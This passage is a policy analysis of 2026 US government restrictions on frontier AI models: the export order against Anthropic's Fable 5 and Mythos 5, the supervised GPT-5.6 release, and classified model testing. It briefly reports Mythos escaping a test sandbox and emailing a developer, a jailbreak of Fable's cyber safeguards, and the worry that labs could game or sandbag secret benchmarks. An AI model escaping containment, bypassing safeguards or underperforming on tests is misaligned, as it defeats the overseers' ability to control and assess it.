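In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His departure is some of the strongest evidence that individuals are sincere, because people do not usually resign from well-paid jobs to help with marketing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Such warnings are awkward for the companies, because if they are right, a sincere company would have to explain why it keeps racing. Anthropic usually answers that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers, an answer that also suits its commercial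 interests.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that both explanations can be true. He thinks Anthropic believes what it says about safety, and that what it thinks safety requires is repeatedly good for its business too. When the company released Fable 5, for example, it secretly made the model less helpful to people building frontier models. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might have weaker safeguards, but the measure also hindered competitors. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and soon replaced it with an open one, under which Fable passes such requests to an older model and tells the user.

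Thompson is probably right about many of the requests, but Anthropic's proposed blocking power is hard to explain by advantage alone. A lab's motives would matter if a government tried to impose secrecy. A lab that cared only about revenue would accept secret research and government guards but fight any limit on sales, while one that believed its own warnings should accept a long delay to a dangerous model, provided it trusted the process. No lab has yet had to decide whether to accept such a delay under a process it had asked for.

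### Whether the labs invited the restrictions

On 12 June 2026, two days after Amodei's essay came out, the government issued its export order against Anthropic's two newest models. Gyges (2026) wrote in *Did Anthropic Ask for This?* that the company had "directly asked for this to happen", and quoted Amodei's call for a power to block releases. Thompson asked why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

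On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not follow those principles. The legal publication Lawfare also contrasted the protections Amodei had asked for with what it called a "standardless export letter". This is a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy, because a company can support a government power and still object when the government uses it without legal safeguards.

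It answers the charge of imprudence less well. Amodei began his essay by complaining that AI advances much faster than Congress can legislate. If he persuaded officials that a model was comparable to a nuclear weapon, they would want to act before Congress had written the careful law he proposed. They would have to use powers they already had, and Anthropic could not choose which ones. One of those powers was export control, which Anthropic had itself recommended for some model weights in 2025.

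There is little evidence that the company's language caused the order, though. Two days is a short time for an essay to change policy, and Anthropic understood that officials were reacting to a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. OpenAI had asked for a voluntary partnership and warned less about its own products, yet it later objected to government-approved access to GPT-5.6. Officials seem to respond to what a model can do, and would probably have noticed these models however the labs described them. The warnings may have done more to make such an order seem reasonable to the public and other officials.

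*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post on the blog Out of Control, suggested that Anthropic might even benefit from the order. It set a precedent for blocking a model, and once it was lifted, the company could offer its licensing scheme as the moderate alternative. But the emergency order cut off every customer, a heavy loss to accept for a stronger argument, and Anthropic could not have known that officials would lift it.

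Amodei wrote that people worry about AI because "they correctly perceive that its risks are real", and he considers it his duty to keep being open about those risks. He rejects the idea that AI companies have a public relations problem and should sound more cheerful. Labs that played down the dangers might avoid some restrictions for a while, but officials would then discover a dangerous model through a theft or an accident, when they would be even more likely to issue an improvised order.

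## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had already restricted one of its best models before the government restricted two others. Its staff had been using Mythos since February 2026, but the public learned of it only from a leak at the end of March. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers can exploit. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, reports that, according to Anthropic, it found such flaws in every operating system and browser. When testers asked it to try to escape from a closed environment, it got out and emailed one of its developers to tell him.

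Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations, including banks, software makers and communications companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. The arrangement, Project Glasswing, grew from about 20 organisations to 150, and in June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more in 15 countries. No government had ordered this arrangement, which made the public wait two months, longer than the government's later order lasted.

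### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government over military use of its models. It was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, but it barred the Pentagon from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term.

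According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials at that meeting threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act so they could use Claude on their own terms. The Act is a Cold War law for directing private industry in the interests of national defence. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused to give way and called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

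On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. He did not use the Defense Production Act, as RANE's *Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban Puts U.S. AI Lead at Risk* (2026) notes. Hegseth also said that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that reached the company on 4 March was much narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

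Courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found it to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority said the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

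The Pentagon wanted freer use of Claude, not secrecy, and the label made Anthropic lose government work without taking anything away from the public. The threat to use the Defense Production Act matters more here. If officials could force a lab to supply its best model on their terms, they would have part of what a government AI project offers without having to run one. So far they have only threatened to use the Act this way, so nobody knows whether a court would allow it.

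### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

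Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of the safeguards. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic to hold the models back, without success.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Late that night Anthropic switched off both models for every customer but kept its other models on sale.

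Lutnick's second letter let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. The letter and Anthropic's timeline both date this partial return to 26 June, though some accounts put it on 18 June. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July.

A government with no licensing system for AI took a leading commercial product off the market in a few hours. This largely settles whether governments can restrict a model, at least for short periods and when it runs on its maker's computers. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, a letter three days later would have done very little to restrict the model.

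### The legal basis

Commentators had to guess which law the secret letter relied on until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

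Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, with no public consultation. Commerce had used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler, the department's export-control chief, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

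The order applied to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person under the rule is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Releasing the technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco therefore counts as an export to Canada, but releasing it to a Canadian colleague with a green card does not.

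To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's immigration status, which it had no reliable way to check. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States. Checking was even harder for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee can use a model without logging in to it. Because criminal penalties applied from the first evening, a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply. With a month's notice, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving many Americans.

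It is doubtful that the law allowed all this. Fable's customers use it over the internet and never receive its weights or code. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to require licences for the whole world.

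The government's best argument is probably that distillation makes selling access much the same as handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export for ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority more plausible. The regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks, so they might cover some of a model's answers. But that would justify controlling only those answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

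On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, while the suit was pending. The government can impose a short restriction even if its legal position is weak, because the company has to comply first and challenge it afterwards. A court would have time to rule on an order meant to last a year.

### The stated reason and Anthropic's answer

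Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but gave no details. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

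All of these reasons concern hacking. None of the officials said that the models could speed up AI research or that selling them would help a rival lab build better ones. The order therefore shows that the government will restrict a model that it thinks people could use to do harm, but it is much weaker evidence that the government would withhold a model to keep a research lead.

Anthropic answered the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. It added that no safeguard in the industry resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. After two more weeks of tests, the company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do everything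 Fable had done in Amazon's report. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did not keep this ability from China's armed forces.

On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better technical argument. It had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had compared, so other people could repeat the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The government published no evidence. Kessler said only that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that another part of the department did such evaluations.

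Officials may have had reasons they did not publish. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos, but warns that this rests on anonymous sources. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a different worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would be a good reason to shorten the list of Mythos partners, but it does not explain why Fable had to be withdrawn for everyone.

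### The terms of the return

The 26 June letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the approved institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

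When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks itself, to tell the government about malicious activity and to help write standards for later models. In its own, longer list of commitments, the company said it would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to set aside staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint work.

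Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling Is Targeted*, the administration had earlier wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, which many experts thought impossible, but officials accepted weaker ones.

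To make future disputes less improvised, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On such a scale, a jailbreak that only let Fable do what weaker models already do would score low on the first measure, and officials would have had to explain why they were acting despite that score.

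The government gave up a restriction and gained information that makes it more likely to notice a strategically important model. But Anthropic promised early access for testing before broad release. It did not clearly promise to show officials a model it meant to use only for its own research, which is the kind that automated research makes most valuable.

### Whether the order was political leverage

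Many people suspected that the order had more to do with Anthropic than with Fable. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported that the Pentagon had reaffirmed the company's supply-chain label only the week before. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that a government able to turn off its models at will could hinder the sale.

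There is also a good deal of evidence against this view. The warning came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor with reason to want the company to do well. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they used the law. Anthropic was also not the only lab under pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic refused a government request, and that alone could explain much of the difference in their treatment.

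Most likely, a real warning started the affair, and bad relations made both sides quicker to escalate. A grudge against one company would be little help in predicting how the government will treat the others, but Kessler's testimony in July suggests a wider policy. When asked what would make the next lab cooperate with the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, he answered that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

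Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress objected to how the order was issued in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether he had skipped a consultation process that the 2018 Act requires. They did not argue that the government should never restrict a model.

### Foreign researchers inside the lab

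Lutnick's letter of 12 June also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. American staff could still use them for research while customers had no access, so for two weeks the order widened the gap between the models available inside the company and those available to the public.

Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. If it lasted, it would also make it very hard for American labs to hire abroad. Officials seem to have recognized at least the first difficulty, because they exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 in the first round of relief, before they restored public access to Fable.

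A second order like this would do more harm than the first, because Claude does a growing share of the work of building Anthropic's models. A researcher at such a lab who loses access to the best internal model loses much of what they need to do their job.

This part of the order is also the easiest to defend in court, because some employees work directly with a model's weights, which Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both describe as the clearest case of controlled technology. A future administration could therefore bar foreign researchers from a lab's most advanced weights with a stronger legal case than Lutnick had, and without taking any models off the market.

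### The reaction of allied governments

The order made no exception for allies, despite the administration's promise to share American AI with trusted countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but British users lost access to the model on 12 June along with everyone else.

Semafor reported that European officials complained about their new dependence on decisions made in Washington. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Trump and the other G7 leaders met Amodei and other AI executives at a summit in Evian, France, that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

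In the longer term, allies can also build their own models. RUSI cites a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British consortium, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such programmes take more than a few days to put together, so the order is unlikely to have caused them, but it gave their supporters a strong example by showing that an ally could lose access to a frontier model overnight.

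The partial return did little to reassure them. The 26 June list covered American institutions, and when Anthropic announced the end of the controls four days later, it was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international Glasswing partners. A foreign bank or power company that had been using Mythos to repair its systems had to wait longer than its American counterparts, although attackers could strike either. RUSI expects some countries to turn instead to open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

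## The limited release of GPT-5.6 and the classified review of new models

The government handled OpenAI's next model more quietly than it had handled Anthropic's. In late June 2026, while Fable 5 was still off the market, White House officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI agreed but objected publicly, and it released the model to everyone 13 days later. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary review of new models, but the agencies had not finished designing it.

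### Executive Order 14409

Most of the order concerns the government's own computer defences. It directs agencies to secure their networks, set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate.

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of how good new AI models are at hacking. A model that passes a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director must consult several other officials before deciding, but the wording leaves some doubt whether the director decides only where the threshold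 lies or also which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a lab has no right to see how its model scored.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. Under it, a lab can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the lab and the government choose together. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, though many news reports described them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves.

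Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. It does not stop an agency from using other powers, and a later clause preserves the authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore issue its export order against Anthropic ten days later without breaching this order.

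The review is poorly suited to catching a model whose main value lies in AI research, because the classified test measures hacking. Skill at hacking and skill at AI research probably rise together, since both depend on writing and understanding code, but a model could be strong at AI research and still fall below the hacking threshold. The 30-day period is also measured back from a planned release to partners, so it would never apply to a model that a lab kept for its own research, and the lab is not required to ask for a designation.

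The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies define covered models too narrowly. It also warned that the review would make federal systems an attractive target for spies, because they would hold sensitive details about many labs' models.

### The draft that Trump dropped in May

The government already had a voluntary testing programme, run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dating from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in early May 2026. But CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the hacking expertise of the intelligence agencies, and because of Anthropic's Mythos,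 some officials had concluded that the government needed both.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had called the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks had attended briefings on the draft earlier in the week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it.

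Sacks feared that a voluntary review would work as a licensing system and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

The two labs most affected had favoured the draft. In 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane had asked for a "purely voluntary" partnership with the government, but he was now telling reporters that some version of CAISI's classified testing should become a national requirement. Some of Trump's supporters wanted more than the draft offered. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged the president that week to test and approve powerful models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters,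 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its poll is weaker evidence than an independent one.

Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version. The main visible change was that the review was cut from up to 90 days to up to 30. The signed order repeats word for word the disclaimer of mandatory licensing that Frazier and Rozenshtein had quoted from the leaked draft.

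Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a 90-day review would have had drawbacks. Labs that took part would release models later than those that did not, and CAISI might not have had enough staff, since labs had recently released six models within three months. They still supported the draft because without it, the government would seek access to models through private contacts, on terms that varied from case to case. They also warned that the government would then respond to an emergency hastily and excessively. The export order against Anthropic came less than three weeks later. Trump had signed the revised order by then, but agencies had until August to build the review process, so officials did not yet have a more orderly process to use.

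### GPT-5.6 from request to release

Two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

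Altman told his staff about the limited release on Wednesday 24 June. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", as The Information reported. Lutnick had also telephoned Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that senior officials already knew of the plan for a limited release, but Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

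The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). It covered Sol, the strongest model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

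OpenAI's tests gave officials some reason for concern. On one benchmark of hacking ability, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But Sol did not reach the level OpenAI calls critical. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. Nobody outside the government can say whether Sol would have counted as a covered frontier model, because the threshold is classified and the agencies had until August to set it.

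CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and two days later all three models went on general sale. In *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, Smillie (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent. Altman did not say what OpenAI had changed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the models safer. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

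### What "voluntary" meant in practice

A White House official disputed that the government had given any permission, telling Axios, in *Scoop*, that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary. It told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent the government customers' names and received feedback.

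The official was right about the law, since OpenAI received no order and faced no stated penalty. But Anthropic had turned down a request to hold back two models, and it lost both to an export order less than two weeks before OpenAI had to decide. Lutnick had signed that order and was now calling Altman. OpenAI could reasonably expect that a refusal might harm it far more than a short delay would.

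Fear of an order was probably not OpenAI's only reason. The company began working with officials on the release before the Anthropic order, and Altman told staff that a limited preview was the fastest way to a wide release. Cooperation also gave OpenAI a chance to influence the framework, which the agencies were still writing. Outsiders cannot separate these motives, but the Anthropic order could affect OpenAI's decision without a threat from the government.

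Critics described the result as a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called it "informal" licensing. In some ways a lab is worse off than under a formal system, which would normally have published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. *The problem with US AI policy* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses could not plan without rules. An informal request is also hard to challenge in court. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the export order, but a company that could not get GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge.

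Sacks had therefore been right that "voluntary" review could turn into something like licensing, which took about a month. He was less right about the cause, because the pressure on OpenAI came largely from export powers that the government had held since long before Trump signed the order.

### Who chooses the partners

The government had begun to influence access lists before GPT-5.6. In May, Insurance Journal reported that the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, but Anthropic announced a larger expansion in June.

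On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House again said that participation was voluntary, and CNBC's sources again disagreed. Quartz (2026) described the same report more cautiously, writing that the administration was "moving to take control" of these decisions. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, so its report is better evidence of what officials wanted than of how much control they had.

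Quartz called Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. The June order had called for one, but only to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. If Gold Eagle is that clearinghouse, officials gave it a much larger job than the order described.

The best argument for letting officials help choose who gets a model early is that they may know things a lab does not, such as a partner's ties to a foreign intelligence service. They can also see which power companies or hospitals most need to repair their systems. But Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that this role would let officials pick winners and losers, and that firms left off the list might be less prepared for new attacks. A bank that gets a strong model a month before its competitors also gains a commercial advantage, regardless of why the bank was chosen.

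### Secrecy about the government's tests

The White House finished the framework on 3 August without disclosing its text, how it would measure models or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

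A leaked detail suggests that officials had narrowed their aims. Semafor relayed a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top models and exempt cheaper ones. The GPT-5.6 preview had held back Terra and Luna as well as Sol, even though OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as its existing GPT-5.5.

CAISI published evaluations of some models until June. That month, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models for the government, as it did with GPT-5.6. The agencies finished the framework in August, but the AI Now Institute noted that month that the government's evaluations were still not public.

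Keeping tests secret is different from keeping models secret. A government could publish every test result while holding a model back for months, or let labs sell every model without telling anyone how it had tested them. Secret tests do not in themselves widen the internal-public gap, but they make restrictions harder to question, because outsiders cannot see whether a model that officials delayed was more dangerous than one they allowed.

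There is a good case for classifying the test itself. The NSA would probably use its own knowledge of hacking to write it, and publishing the questions could show attackers what to try. Labs might also train their models to score low on a test they had seen. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that labs could "game" benchmarks to avoid regulation. A column in Semafor said that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start in understanding new capabilities. According to the column, the government would want to keep some of those capabilities private for use in its own cyber operations.

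These reasons do not justify hiding the whole framework. The executive order classifies only the benchmarking process and neither requires nor forbids the White House to publish the rest. Officials could say how long a review takes, what makes a company a trusted partner and how a lab can dispute a decision without revealing any test questions. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" or see which organisations had helped shape the framework. The Semafor column acknowledged that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

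The case for stopping CAISI's reports is weakest for Chinese models. In a letter of 26 June, published by his office as *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He cited its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so China or anyone else can run the same tests, and keeping the results secret mainly deprives American buyers of a warning. A report on an unreleased American model, however, could reveal to attackers what they would soon be able to do. Budd supported a role for the NSA and asked only that CAISI's public work continue alongside it.

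On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists proposed changes that would keep the test classified. It objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It wanted the Pentagon to appoint independent federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centres have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI companies. Agencies with cleared staff would still make the final decision. The federation also asked for published criteria for trusted partners, since no such criteria had been published four months after the order.

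### The request about Britain's testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The institute, set up in 2023, has voluntary agreements to test leading labs' models before release. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

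Anthropic seems to have complied already. It had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. It was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

A senior official gave Politico two reasons. The labs are American companies, and the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". British testers had examined GPT-5.5 and the safeguards on Fable 5 earlier in 2026. American agencies may have tested first in those cases too, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

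The request is a stronger sign of a preference for secrecy than the limits on GPT-5.6. Britain is a close ally, and its institute tests models for dangers and does not compete with the labs. Giving the institute early access would mean a few more people could leak a model, but its experienced testers might find a flaw that American agencies had missed. Britain loses little if the American review takes only a few days, but if the review takes the full 30 days and the lab then launches at once, the institute may get the model too late to test it before release.

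Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) linked the request to officials' worries about the cybersecurity risks of stronger models, and again no official mentioned automated research.

### The split among Trump's technology allies

The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 divided people who had backed Trump's approach to AI. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Sacks recalled in late June that the president had chosen to win the race with China by being "pro-innovation", and wrote that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Two weeks earlier, however, he had cited national security as a reason for concern about Fable's capabilities.

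Opponents made two main arguments. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the restrictions "hugely bearish" because investors would pay less for a lab if officials could delay its best product. Others worried that the restrictions would slow American labs but not Chinese ones. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems as good as the best American ones at cybersecurity. If so, a month's delay mainly gives defenders time to use the American model to repair flaws.

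Some investors and executives mainly wanted clearer rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported regulation but said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, whose company sells AI subscriptions, thought government involvement was important and wanted a better balance between safety and access. A published framework would have eased the unpredictability they complained about, but the White House then decided not to publish one.

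By September, Musk, who had helped stop the May order, was calling for safety measures to catch up with the technology, as were Altman and Amodei. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang continued to play down the danger, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier labs circulated inside the administration but stalled, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

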